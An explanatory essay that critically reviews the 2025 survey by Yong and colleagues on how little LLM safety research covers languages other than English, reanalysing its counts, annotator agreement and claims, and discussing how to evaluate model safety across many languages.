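# How much LLM safety research is only about English: the 2025 survey by Yong and colleagues

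## What the survey set out to measure and how the papers were counted

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) surveys which languages researchers study when they work on the safety of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its five authors are Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach of Brown University, and Beyza Ermis, Marzieh Fadaee and Julia Kreutzer of Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere. They released a preprint in May 2025, and the peer-reviewed version appeared that November in the proceedings of EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology.

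The survey measures how much LLM safety research covers languages other than English. Yong and colleagues collected papers from 2020 to 2024 and recorded which languages each one studied. They did not test models themselves. They used the counts to measure the "language gap", the difference between the amount of safety research on English and the amount on other languages. The gap can be expressed as a number of papers or as a share of all papers, and one can grow while the other shrinks.

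### Why the language of a safety study matters

An LLM first learns to continue text from an enormous collection in many languages. In safety training, developers then show it harmful requests along with the answers they want, or reward it for harmless replies, until it refuses such requests or answers them safely. Most of the data for safety training is in English or Chinese, according to Yong and colleagues. A model may therefore understand a harmful request in Zulu well enough to answer it, although nobody trained it to refuse that request in Zulu.

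In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave leading models of the time the same malicious prompts in different languages. The models gave unsafe answers much more often in languages with less training data. Translating the English safety data would solve only part of the problem, because what counts as harmful depends on the place. In South-East Asia, for instance, "banana" is an insult for a person of Asian descent who seems to have given up their own culture for Western ways, and a filter built from English slurs would probably miss it.

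Yong and colleagues looked at developers' technical reports for the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. Of the 24 models with a technical report, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only 5 had reports describing safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) in several languages. In the same month as the preprint, Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) described a large gap in capability and safety between a few dominant languages and the rest in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*.

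High-resource languages have large digital collections of text and plenty of labelled data, meaning examples that people have marked with the right answer, while low-resource languages have little of either. In *The #BenderRule*, published in The Gradient, the linguist Emily Bender (2019) listed only English, Mandarin, Arabic and French as high-resource, with German, Portuguese, Spanish and Finnish as possible additions. Even among these languages English stands out, with 961 resources in one catalogue she consulted, compared with 103 for Mandarin.

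Two earlier counts show how unevenly languages were covered before the survey. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes by available data and found 88% of them in the lowest class, which has almost no data. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPrompts*, catalogued 144 open datasets for testing or improving LLM safety and found that 113 of them (78.5%) were in English only.

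The survey also discusses Bender's rule, "Always name the language(s) you're working on", which applies even when the language is English. Bender argued for this in 2011, and several researchers independently named the rule after her in 2019. She worries that a method tuned on English may depend on features of English, such as its fairly fixed word order or the spaces between its words. If a paper doesn't name its language, its result looks as if it holds for language in general. Yong and colleagues add that a safeguard that works in one language may fail in another, so readers need to know which languages it has been checked in. Compliance was patchy well before LLMs became dominant in the field. Ducel, Fort and colleagues (2022), in *Do we Name the Languages we Study?*, examined nearly 14,000 papers, most with automatic classifiers, and found that 30 to 40% of papers at ACL, the field's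 flagship conference, broke the rule.

### Which venues the survey covers

Yong and colleagues collected papers from the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They used papers from the association's conferences and workshops, which researchers call \*ACL venues and which include ACL and EMNLP. They left out the large machine-learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML because they believe \*ACL venues publish the most linguistically diverse work.

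That belief has some support. In *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025) searched several archives for papers on social bias in multilingual or non-English models. Of the 106 they kept, 97 came from the ACL Anthology and none from NeurIPS, which they also searched. They did not search ICLR or ICML, and they call the pattern suggestive, not conclusive. Yong and colleagues also included workshops, which favours diversity, since Joshi and colleagues found workshops among the most inclusive venues in language technology.

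If the language gap is larger at machine-learning conferences, including them would have made English look even more dominant. Leaving them out was a large omission. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences and, using a narrower definition of safety than the survey's, found most of the safety papers at four machine-learning conferences. But it labelled topics, methods and harms, not languages, so the larger gap at those conferences is an inference that neither paper has measured.

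Other omissions probably have the opposite effect, leading the survey to understate non-English work. Researchers who study one country's language may publish in regional conferences or journals, or only as preprints, and the survey counts none of these. It also leaves out rejected papers. Bender argued that reviewers tend to treat work on other languages as "language specific" and so less important than the same work on English, and *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026) looks for this bias in peer reviews. If reviewers do have it, the published record understates how much non-English safety work people do. It is unknown how large the effect is or whether it outweighs that of the missing machine-learning papers.

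### What the keyword filter lets through

The authors kept Anthology papers whose abstracts contain "safe" or "safety". They wanted to limit how much they had to read by hand, and they describe the two words as a good proxy for the range of LLM safety work. They report no test of the proxy, such as reading a sample of the excluded abstracts.

A keyword filter like this lets in irrelevant papers, such as one whose abstract is about road safety or calls some assumption "safe", but a human reader can remove these later. It also misses relevant papers, which is harder to fix because no reader ever sees them. A paper on hate speech in Hindi or misinformation in Swahili may use neither keyword, even though toxicity and false statements are among the survey's topics. Röttger and colleagues decided against keyword search for their own review partly because it misses datasets of toxic conversations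 and tests for bias that never mention safety.

Gamboa and colleagues found their 97 Anthology papers by searching for "bias", "fair", "toxic", "harm" and "stereotyp" together with words for languages. The survey's final set has 49 papers that study any language besides English, across all safety topics. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Gamboa and colleagues set no starting year and included techniques that predate LLMs. Even so, the survey's filter probably missed most of this work on bias.

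The same filter also drops English papers on bias and hate speech, possibly a great many, so the survey does not necessarily exaggerate the gap. It overstates the English *share* only if the missing papers are more often non-English than the ones it kept. That seems plausible to me, because hate speech and stereotypes are tied to particular societies in a way that jailbreaking algorithms are not, but this is reasoning, not a measurement. The gap in *number* could well be wider than the survey reports, if more of the missing papers are English than non-English.

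Silva and Oduro had a language model read every title and abstract instead of using a longer list of keywords. They point out that "alignment" can refer to lining up images and "bias" can be a purely statistical term, so each added keyword brings in more irrelevant papers.

### Labelling topics and languages

The authors themselves gave each remaining paper one of seven topic labels. They simplified these labels from an existing taxonomy of LLM risks to suit the kind of safety work that \*ACL venues publish.

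| Label | Work it covers |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaking attacks | Prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and methods to detect them |
| Toxicity and bias | Toxic content and stereotypes in training data or in output |
| Factuality and hallucination | Nonsensical, unfaithful or false output |
| AI privacy | Memorised data, leaks of private data, and ways to make a model forget |
| Policy | Governance, regulation and ethical guidelines |
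| LLM alignment | Work that spans several topics above, or belongs to safety but fits none of them |
| Not related to safety | Everything else |

A finer set of topic labels would have allowed more precise comparisons, because "LLM alignment" is partly a catch-all. Yong and colleagues expect most errors to be in the topic labels. Confusing one of the first six labels with another does not change the overall language count, since only the last label removes a paper from it.

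The survey sorts papers into three groups by language. An English-only paper has all its data and tests in English. A single-language non-English paper studies one language other than English, and a multilingual paper studies two or more languages, which may include English. A separate label records whether the paper names the languages it studies.

Where a paper did not name its languages, Yong and colleagues looked up its training and test datasets and took the languages from those. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* relies on the same kind of inference. Its labelling instructions include an abstract that mentions only two benchmarks, both standard English ones, and give English as the correct label. Marking such papers "unknown" would have left about half of the English-only papers out of the English-only count, because they never name English. With the look-up, however, a hurried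 annotator can overlook a second language that a paper mentions only in passing and label the paper English-only. Yong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think it is small for papers mainly about multilingual safety, since those state their languages openly.

The labels record whether a language is present, not how well a paper covers it. One dataset in the catalogue by Röttger and colleagues spans 106 languages, with test cases machine-translated from English. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), which audited safety datasets one language at a time, found that some material presented as written by native speakers was machine-translated from English. The survey counts a paper that uses such data as multilingual, just as it does a paper with native speakers' own examples. So the count, if anything, overstates the amount of non-English research.

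### How well the annotators agreed

To check the labels, the authors ran four comparisons between pairs of annotators, each on a different set of 20 papers. Two annotators independently labeled each of these 80 papers.

| Label | Measure | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Cohen's kappa | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Has a non-English language | Cohen's kappa | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Names its languages | Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.04 |
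| Languages covered | Jaccard similarity | 0.96 | 0.05 |

Cohen's kappa measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce. If *p* is the share of papers on which they agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose one annotator marks 4 of 20 papers as having a non-English language, the other marks 5, and they differ on a single paper. They agree on 95% of the papers. By chance they would both say "yes" on 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of papers and both say "no" on 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%, so *c* is 0.65 and kappa is 0.30 / 0.35, or about 0.86. If each marks 4 and they differ on two papers, kappa falls to about 0.69. An average of 0.81 corresponds to roughly one or two disagreements in every 20 papers. In sets this small, one more or one fewer disagreement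 changes kappa considerably, which helps explain the large standard deviations in the first two rows.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. In one check by Silva and Oduro, two language models agreed on 85% of papers, but kappa was only 0.46 because most papers received the same answer. Most of the surveyed papers are also English-only, so kappa is a sensible choice.

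Jaccard similarity is the number of items that appear on both of two lists, divided by the number that appear on either. If one annotator records English, Arabic and Hindi and the other records only English and Arabic, the score is 2/3. Unlike kappa, it does not correct for chance agreement. Two annotators who both record only English score 1, and English alone is the right answer for most of the papers, so the 0.96 is less impressive than it looks beside the kappas.

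None of these scores can reveal an error that both annotators make, such as missing the same language in the same appendix.

### How many papers "nearly 300" is

Yong and colleagues labelled nearly 300 publications, then removed the 28% that had nothing to do with LLM safety. They describe their survey as a review of nearly 300 LLM safety publications, but that figure includes the papers they removed. The bars in their chart of papers per year add up to 218, and the findings are based on those papers. If 218 papers remained after a 28% cut, there were about 303 at the start.

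The preprint by Yong and colleagues links to the annotations on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, but the EMNLP version does not. Each row of the dataset gives a paper's title, abstract, year, proceedings, and topic and language labels, so readers can check the labels against the papers and redo the count. The dataset card lists 310 rows, and removing 28% would leave about 223 papers instead of 218. Neither version of the paper explains the difference, which is too small to affect any conclusion.

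## What the counts show and how later reviewers received them

Of the 218 LLM safety papers that Yong and colleagues counted at \*ACL venues from 2020 to 2024, 169 are English-only and 49 study at least one other language. The first two columns of counts below come from the survey's bar chart, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Year | English-only papers | All other papers | Difference | English-only share |
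|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 18 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 83 | 77% |

### The gap grew in number but not as a share

The survey's abstract reports a "significant and growing language gap". The difference between the number of English-only papers and all others did grow, from 5 in 2020 to 83 in 2024, but the English-only share did not. It was 86% in 2020 and 77% in 2024. The early shares are unreliable. There were only seven papers in 2020, so relabelling one would move that year's share by 14 percentage points. The shares for 2023 and 2024 are more reliable and differ by less than a percentage point. Between those years, English-only papers grew 4.5-fold and all other papers 4.4-fold.

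Yong and colleagues also write that the increase is "disproportionately concentrated in English-only research", but their own bar chart does not support this. Between 2023 and 2024 the yearly total rose by 119 papers, of which 92, or 77%, were English-only, almost the same share that English-only papers already had. Measured from 2020, English-only papers again account for 77% of the increase, which is below their 86% share in 2020. The statement in the same paragraph that the proportional imbalance "remains" is more accurate.

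A rising English-only share would mean that English was crowding out work on other languages. If the share is constant, work on other languages is growing as fast as the field, and the gap in the number of papers widens because there are more papers of every kind. Even so, there were only 35 papers in 2024 for dozens of languages other than English.

English seems to dominate safety research about as much as it dominates language technology as a whole, so the cause is probably not specific to safety. In the survey, 78% of safety papers over the whole period are about English. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* covers 7,906 papers on all topics from language-technology conferences between 2023 and 2025, and 6,152 of them (also 78%) are about English. The comparison is rough, because a language model labelled the larger corpus, mostly from titles and abstracts, and that corpus includes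 few workshop papers. It does not support the suggestion by Yong and colleagues that inequalities between languages may be even more pronounced in safety research than in language technology generally.

### Which languages appear, and in what company

English appears in nearly ten times as many of the surveyed papers as Chinese, the second most studied language. The survey's chart of language frequencies has a break in its vertical axis, with English above the break and some 40 other languages at about 20 papers or fewer.

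The chart also gives, for each language, the average number of languages covered by the papers that include it. This average is low for English, which most papers study alone. It is higher for Chinese, Arabic and Spanish, which appear mainly in multilingual papers, and higher still for Swahili and Telugu. It is highest for Afrikaans, which appears in only one paper, covering about 30 languages. A paper that broad has little room for the slurs, taboos or political disputes of any one language. As counter-examples, Yong and colleagues commend two 2021 papers, one by Nakov and colleagues on disinformation in Bulgarian social media and one by Niraula and colleagues on offensive language in Nepali.

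The abstract sums this up by saying that non-English languages are "rarely studied as a standalone language". That is true of most individual languages but less so of papers. The survey does not print the number of single-language non-English papers, but its other percentages allow a good estimate. It reports that 19.2% of multilingual papers and 25.0% of single-language non-English papers appeared in workshops. With 49 papers in the two groups together, the only fraction that rounds to 19.2% is 5 out of 26. That leaves about 23 papers for the other group, and the nearest fit for 25.0% is 6 out of 24. (The total is then 50, one more than in the yearly bars, which is a small mismatch like the one between the paper and its released dataset.)

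Roughly half of the non-English papers concentrate on one language. The averages in the chart don't show this, because a 30-language paper counts toward the average for all 30 languages, while a paper on Nepali counts toward only one. A language with one paper of its own and one appearance in a 30-language study averages 15.5 languages per paper. Single-language non-English papers make up about 11% of the safety papers, compared with 4% of the general corpus in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*. The labelling methods differ too much to rely on the exact ratio, but the comparison doesn't suggest that safety researchers neglect single-language work more than their colleagues do.

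English-only papers also outnumber multilingual papers in all six safety topics. Yong and colleagues see the largest disparities in alignment and jailbreaking, and almost no multilingual work on privacy or policy. Toxicity and bias show a similar pattern, although culture plainly matters there. The chart plots counts, so a topic with many papers can show a large difference even if its English-only share is ordinary. The 49 non-English papers average about eight per topic, too few to rank the topics with any confidence. A policy paper may also contain no language data, and the survey does not explain how the annotators chose a language for such papers.

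### Half of the English-only papers never name English

Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never use the word "English", while every paper on a single non-English language and every multilingual paper names the languages it covers. Yong and colleagues call this a systematic bias in reporting.

The perfect record of the other papers is partly unavoidable, since it is hard to write about hate speech in Nepali without mentioning Nepali. The 50.6% is more informative. In the introduction, Yong and colleagues describe this figure by saying that only half of English safety publications "document the limitations of their language coverage", but their count uses a lower standard. A paper passes if it mentions English at all, even if it never discusses whether its safeguard would work in Turkish.

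If about 85 of the 218 papers break Bender's rule, the rate for safety research as a whole is 39%. Ducel and colleagues found a rate of 30 to 40% for ACL papers in general, so safety research looks much like the wider field here too.

### Whether non-English papers face a higher barrier

Most papers in each of the three groups appeared at conferences, but 25% of single-language non-English papers appeared at workshops, compared with 17% of English-only papers, a difference Yong and colleagues report as a 46% higher relative likelihood. In the preprint, they took this as a sign that non-English work faces a higher barrier at prestigious conferences. In the EMNLP version, they present this barrier as only one possible reason. Another is that workshops may be better at fostering new research areas.

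The difference could also be due to chance. If the 24 single-language papers had appeared at workshops at the same 17% rate as English-only papers, there would have been about four workshop papers. There were about six, a difference of about two papers. A standard two-proportion test gives a p-value of about 0.34, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about a third of the time even if both groups had the same underlying rate. Even if all 49 non-English papers were single-language papers, the assumption most favorable to the finding, the p-value would be about 0.2.

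Peer reviews are a better place to look for a barrier. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* used a language model to search 15,645 reviews for comments that judge a paper by its choice of language instead of its merits. The model was first checked against 529 review passages labelled by people. It found such comments in 14.8% of reviews of single-language non-English papers and in 0.4% of reviews of English papers. Some gave unearned praise for studying a neglected language, but more than twice as many were negative. Most of the negative comments demanded that a method work in other languages when the paper had never claimed it would. For example, one reviewer wanted a paper explicitly about Korean to add tests in Japanese.

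The same results lend some support to a footnote in the survey, where Yong and colleagues wonder whether reviewers prefer multilingual papers to single-language non-English ones. Biased comments appeared in 4.2% of reviews of papers that named several languages, less than a third of the single-language rate, and in only 0.3% of reviews of papers that called themselves multilingual without listing their languages. If the 0.3% figure is right, researchers who follow Bender's rule by naming their languages take a small risk of biased reviews. But the figure may be too low, because the model saw only the title, abstract and review, and could have missed bias about a language named deeper in the paper.

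This is evidence of bias in reviews, but it doesn't show that papers were unfairly rejected. Nearly all the public reviews belong to accepted papers, so if biased reviews lead to rejections, the worst cases are missing from the data and the true rate is higher. Part of the difference could also come from the type of paper. Reviewers made these negative comments most often about datasets and benchmarks, and non-English work may be concentrated there. The study covers language technology as a whole, so it makes a barrier for non-English safety papers plausible but doesn't measure one.

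### What the authors asked conference organisers to do

Yong and colleagues make three proposals to the organisers of \*ACL conferences and workshops. The simplest is to publish the languages studied in each paper, which authors enter when they submit through OpenReview, a website for managing peer review. These entries are private. The other two proposals are special conference tracks on multilingual safety and shared tasks built around multilingual safety benchmarks. In a shared task, several teams work on the same problem with the same data.

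Publishing the language field would improve measurement the most. It would record English for papers that never mention it, provided that authors fill it in, and it would let anyone repeat the survey's language count without reading hundreds of papers. Tracks and shared tasks are meant to produce more non-English research, which takes longer.

It is unknown whether organisers have adopted any of the three, though there is one weak hint about the first. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (April 2026) used a language model to infer which languages each paper studied, including papers from EMNLP 2025. This would probably have been unnecessary if the entries for those papers had been public.

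### How later reviewers judged the survey

The most direct published comment comes from Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, a systematic review published at EACL, the European conference in the \*ACL family. They write that Yong and colleagues "extracted only basic information", such as languages and topics, and concentrated on recommendations. This description is fair, since Yong and colleagues recorded a few labels for each of several hundred papers. Krasnodębska and colleagues read far fewer papers but recorded how each dataset was built, which harms it covered and how the researchers scored the models.

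They began in May 2025 with a Google Scholar search that returned about 2,500 results. They screened these in order and stopped at page ten, after two pages in a row yielded nothing new. They then added papers from the references of the *SafetyPrompts* catalogue by Röttger and colleagues and from an AI search tool. They read 68 papers in full and kept 43, published between June 2021 and June 2025. Unlike the survey, the review includes preprints, which make up 13 of the 43.

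The datasets in these papers cover 111 languages, far more than the 40 or so on the survey's chart. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, but languages such as Burmese and Tagalog appear in only one each. About 90% of the datasets include a language from the best-resourced of the six classes that Joshi and colleagues defined, and 8% include one from the lowest class. Most of the 43 papers measure problems without trying to fix them, and only 11 propose a way to make models safer.

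Krasnodębska and colleagues see noticeable growth from late 2023 onwards. This matches the survey, in which non-English papers rose from 2 in 2022 to 8 in 2023 and 35 in 2024. Because Krasnodębska and colleagues excluded English-only work, their numbers cannot show whether the English share changed. Their numbers also cannot show how often researchers study a language on its own. The reviewers say they left out papers on a single language, yet their chart shows ten single-language datasets, more than for any other number of languages.

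Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues were more critical in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026), a review of 50 papers chosen from about 1,500 search results. They argue that the survey and two other earlier works share several limitations, including the lack of a formal review protocol with explicit research questions, criteria for including papers, and the flow diagram required by PRISMA, a reporting standard for systematic reviews.

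This criticism is partly right. The survey has no such diagram, numbered research questions or exact count of the papers it started with, but it does state its venues, years, keywords and exclusion criteria, and it reports how well its annotators agreed. The criticism makes little sense for another of the three works, *The Language Barrier* by Shen and colleagues, which is mainly a set of experiments. Lemofouet and colleagues also present their review as the first PRISMA review devoted to African and low-resource languages. They do not cite Krasnodębska and colleagues, who had published a broader review with explicit research questions and selection criteria five months earlier.

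Their second criticism is that the earlier works group African languages under a generic "low-resource" category. This is wrong about the survey's data, because the language chart shows Swahili, Zulu and Afrikaans separately. It is a fairer criticism of the survey's text, which never discusses African languages as a group. Such a discussion could have usefully pointed out that Hausa, Yoruba and Amharic, each with tens of millions of speakers, are missing from the chart.

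Lemofouet and colleagues also criticize the earlier works for not using models' inner workings to explain why safety training fails to carry over between languages. The survey offers no such explanation, but it lists the question among its priorities for future research.

This criticism does not address the claim that the language gap is growing, which later papers have repeated without saying what grew. Lemofouet and colleagues cite the survey for a "persistent and growing language gap". *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), which introduces a safety test and a filter model for Taiwanese Mandarin, cites it for a "significant and widening" one. Both phrases stay close to the survey's own wording and are true of the number of papers, but a reader who has not seen the survey's bar chart could easily think that English makes up a growing share of the field.

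### What has happened since 2024

No one appears to have published a count of 2025 or 2026 safety papers by language, so it is unclear whether the English-only share has changed. Yong and colleagues hoped that a repeat of their survey a year later would give a more optimistic picture.

Silva and Oduro counted 580 safety papers at ten conferences in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, using their narrower definition of safety, but they did not record languages. If safety research at \*ACL venues had grown at the same rate, it would have gone from 153 papers in 2024 to about 338 in 2025. With the English-only share unchanged at 77%, the difference between the number of English-only papers and the number of other papers would have risen from 83 to about 183. To keep the difference at 83, the share would have had to fall to 62% within a year. The difference will therefore almost certainly keep growing as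 long as the field does, even if researchers turn to other languages fairly quickly. The share is a better measure of whether their priorities have changed.

Other recent evidence is impressionistic. In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 144 papers from six years of TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language technology at \*ACL conferences. They classified the papers by topic but not by language. In their limitations section, they call their paper "anglocentric" and multilingual safety "underexplored", and attribute both to the English focus of the literature they reviewed.

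A recount would now take much less labour than the original. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* tested its language model on 100 papers, and the model identified exactly the right languages in 93. Most of its errors involved papers that assumed English without saying so, or multilingual papers whose exact languages were unclear from the information it was given.

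## How to test a model's safety in many languages

A count of papers measures how much attention researchers give each language, but not how safe models are in it. To measure safety, a tester has to choose languages, find or write prompts in them, score the answers and report the results. Yong and colleagues advise on all four steps and warn against simply adding languages to an existing English test.

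### Choosing the languages

Developers mostly test safety in the languages they used for fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gives red-teaming results for eight languages, six of them high-resource. Yong and colleagues consider this too narrow, because the first round of training includes stray text in many other languages, so a model can often use a language its developer did not intend to support. Other researchers have since adapted Llama 3 to Indonesian, which was not one of the eight. Yong and colleagues also checked leading models' technical reports and found the same mismatch between the languages that models support and those in which developers report safety work.

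No one can test all of the world's 7,000 or so languages in depth. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, an industry brief from the Frontier Model Forum, covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear (CBRN) and cyber threats. It suggests full testing for a few priority languages, basic tests for others, and a minimum "safety floor" for low-resource languages. The Forum would choose the priority languages by number of speakers, variety of scripts and language families, available data, and where likely attackers are. It wants tests of deliberate misuse to cover more languages.

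In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) asked which African languages should enter safety benchmarks first. They ranked each language by available text, model performance, number of speakers, and whether a country where it is spoken has a national AI policy. Only 58 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages reached the top three of their four levels. These were the 57 African languages in a widely used translation test set, plus Nigerian Pidgin.

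These criteria identify languages in which a benchmark is feasible, but not languages in which models are unsafe. They could even steer testers away from the worst failures, because they favor languages in which models perform well. That preference makes some sense, since a model that can barely write a language cannot give much dangerous help in it. The languages that most need testing are probably those that a model writes well but in which it has had little safety training, and a readiness ranking does not single these out.

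### Translated and native-written prompts

The easiest way to test a model's safety in a new language is to translate an existing benchmark. The model then gets the same questions in every language, which makes scores easier to compare, but a translation can change what a prompt means or how harmful it is.

For *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) built XSafety, a test with 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages. Most of the prompts came from a Chinese benchmark, so they first removed those tied to China, such as a question about migrants and crime in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. They ran the rest through Google Translate and paid professional translators $3,000 to proofread the results. The translators changed 15.5% of the text in the first round and 3.4% in the second, and adapted prompts that did not express the harm properly in the target culture.

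Language models can now do most of the work of translating safety tests, but some of their errors are easy to miss. For *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) used them to translate seven English test sets into 11 languages. Some outputs looked like refusals to translate a harmful prompt, and others left out parts of a conversation. In a later check, 1.2% of the audited translations were still in English, although they had passed the automatic format checks. A tester who overlooked these would record an English result as a Bengali or Thai one. Dropping the prompts that a model refuses to translate also distorts the results, because the remaining prompts are probably milder and make the tested model look safer.

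Even a perfect translation of a safety test covers only the harms in the original. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) give the example of IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark with seven categories of its own. These categories include regional separatism and misinterpretations of Pancasila, Indonesia's state philosophy, neither of which appears in the standard Western lists of harms.

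Mustafa and Wu reviewed 27 safety benchmarks and 10 general capability benchmarks. Only 7 of the safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the capability benchmarks. The capability group is small and selective, but it shows that researchers can collect test data in these languages. Of all 37 benchmarks, eight use only native-written material, two use only translations from English, and most of the others mix sources.

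The review also scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine dimensions, such as native data, local categories of harm and results by language. These scores are less reliable than the counts. When a second person re-scored 12 of the benchmarks, the two scorers agreed exactly on 51% of the scores and were within one point of each other on 92%. However, two people choosing at random on a three-point scale would be within one point 78% of the time. Agreement was especially poor on how much of the data was native, with a weighted kappa of 0.21. Mustafa and Wu later made the definitions more precise and corrected some scores.

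Yong and colleagues conclude that native-written benchmarks consistently reveal weaknesses that translated ones miss. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. They cite two benchmarks, IndoSafety and LinguaSafe, and their own scoring classifies both as only partly native-written. A more direct test would give the same model translated and native-written prompts about the same harms.

Text written by native speakers is also expensive to collect, and it doesn't guarantee a representative sample. AfriHate, a hate speech dataset for 15 African languages, took more than 20 institutions to build. AraSafe collected 12,000 prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt. Tests that use one standard language at a time also miss much everyday writing, which can be informal, in dialect or in a mixture of languages.

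*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that results from machine-translated prompts are a lower bound on the true rate of unsafe answers. In the small test it reports, an automatic judge found no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English and 35 unsafe answers (9.3%) to 375 prompts in five other languages. It bases the lower-bound claim on another study, in which English-centred safety filters did much worse once the prompts were fully adapted to African languages. But a filter that misses harmful text is different from a chat model that produces it. Bad translation could also raise the measured rate, for instance if the judge misclassifies a clumsy answer as unsafe.

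Two benchmarks from 2026 try to avoid the weaknesses of plain translation. One of them, *Schützen*, has 3,978 prompts each in German and Bulgarian. It translates existing prompts by hand, replaces names, events and institutions with local ones, and adds 315 new prompts per language about sensitive topics in Germany and Bulgaria, such as disputed history. About a quarter of the prompts are harmless questions that contain alarming words. Claude 3.7, an older Anthropic model, gave safe answers 99.92% of the time in both languages, and the Bulgarian model BgGPT-27B scored 99.57% in Bulgarian. With scores this close to 100%, the test can hardly separate the best models.

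*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests safety filters, not chat models. It has 51,000 items in 13 language settings, two of which are varieties of French. The team had a language model extract rules from 17 regulatory documents in their original languages, then generated prompts and answers directly in each language, without translation. Five language models labelled each item, and the team kept it only if at least four agreed. On a sample, human annotators agreed with the final labels 81.6% of the time.

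This method is much cheaper than hiring native writers, but Turkish text generated by a model may still differ from what Turkish speakers write. Keeping only items on which the models agree probably removes many of the hardest cases. Because the labels follow regulations, the benchmark measures whether a filter can apply a jurisdiction's rules, which may not match what people there consider harmful.

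### Average and worst-case scores

Most multilingual tests report a model's average score over all languages. Yong and colleagues recommend also reporting the worst-case score, the lowest in any tested language. To show the difference, they reused the XSafety results of Wang and colleagues for four models from 2022 and 2023. Each score is the percentage of answers judged safe. The first two columns of numbers below come from the survey, and the last two are calculated from its scores for the eight languages in which all four models have results.

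| Model | Average, all scored languages | Lowest score | Average, eight shared languages | Lowest of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.56 | 62.6 (Bengali) | 87.8 | 79.0 (Japanese) |
| PaLM-2 | 82.17 | 70.1 (Japanese) | 82.6 | 70.1 (Japanese) |
| Llama-2 | 77.53 | 63.5 (Hindi) | 77.5 | 63.5 (Hindi) |
| Vicuna | 69.32 | 18.4 (Bengali) | 78.9 | 36.8 (Hindi) |

ChatGPT has the highest average score, but PaLM-2 has the highest worst-case score. If Bengali is excluded, ChatGPT leads on both measures, so a worst-case ranking can depend heavily on the choice of one language. The difference between the two rankings still matters, because Bengali has about 230 million native speakers.

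Comparing two models' worst-case scores is fair only if both were tested in the same languages. Llama-2's worst-case score of 63.5 is slightly better than ChatGPT's 62.6, but only because Llama-2 has no scores for Arabic or Bengali. On the eight languages they share, ChatGPT's lowest score is 79.0. Adding a language can raise or lower an average, but it can never raise a worst-case score, so a developer who tests fewer languages has a better chance of a good one.

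Yong and colleagues use Vicuna as their example of a high average that hides a failure, which is strange because Vicuna has the lowest average of the four models. Their data contain a better example in the eight shared languages, where Vicuna's average is higher than Llama-2's (78.9 against 77.5) but its lowest score is much worse (36.8 against 63.5). Someone who chose between the two by that average would pick the model that gave unsafe answers to 63% of the Hindi prompts.

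Chance also affects the lowest score more than the average. Suppose a model gives safe answers 90% of the time in each of ten languages, and a tester uses 75 prompts per language. If the chance errors in different languages are independent, the lowest of the ten scores will typically be about 85%. With 2,800 prompts per language, as in XSafety, it will be about 89%.

Even a large test is affected by the judge's errors. For most of XSafety, Wang and colleagues translated the answers into English and asked ChatGPT whether they were safe, so ChatGPT also judged its own answers. Human annotators found its verdicts correct in 88.5% of 1,400 cases. The 11.5% error rate is larger than the 7.5-point gap between the worst-case scores of ChatGPT and PaLM-2. If the judge makes similar errors in every language and for every model, the comparison may still hold, but errors concentrated in answers translated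 from Bengali could change the ranking.

Testers need to check the automatic judge in each language, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends. The Forum cites joint tests led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. In those tests, automatic judges disagreed substantially with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

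Overall accuracy is not enough to check an automatic safety judge. In *Schützen*, the filter Llama Guard 4 agreed with human annotators on 88.2% of Bulgarian answers. But its recall, the share of each class that it identified correctly, averaged only 50.1% across the safe and unsafe classes. A judge that called every answer safe would average 50%. Llama Guard 4's accuracy was high only because most of the answers were safe.

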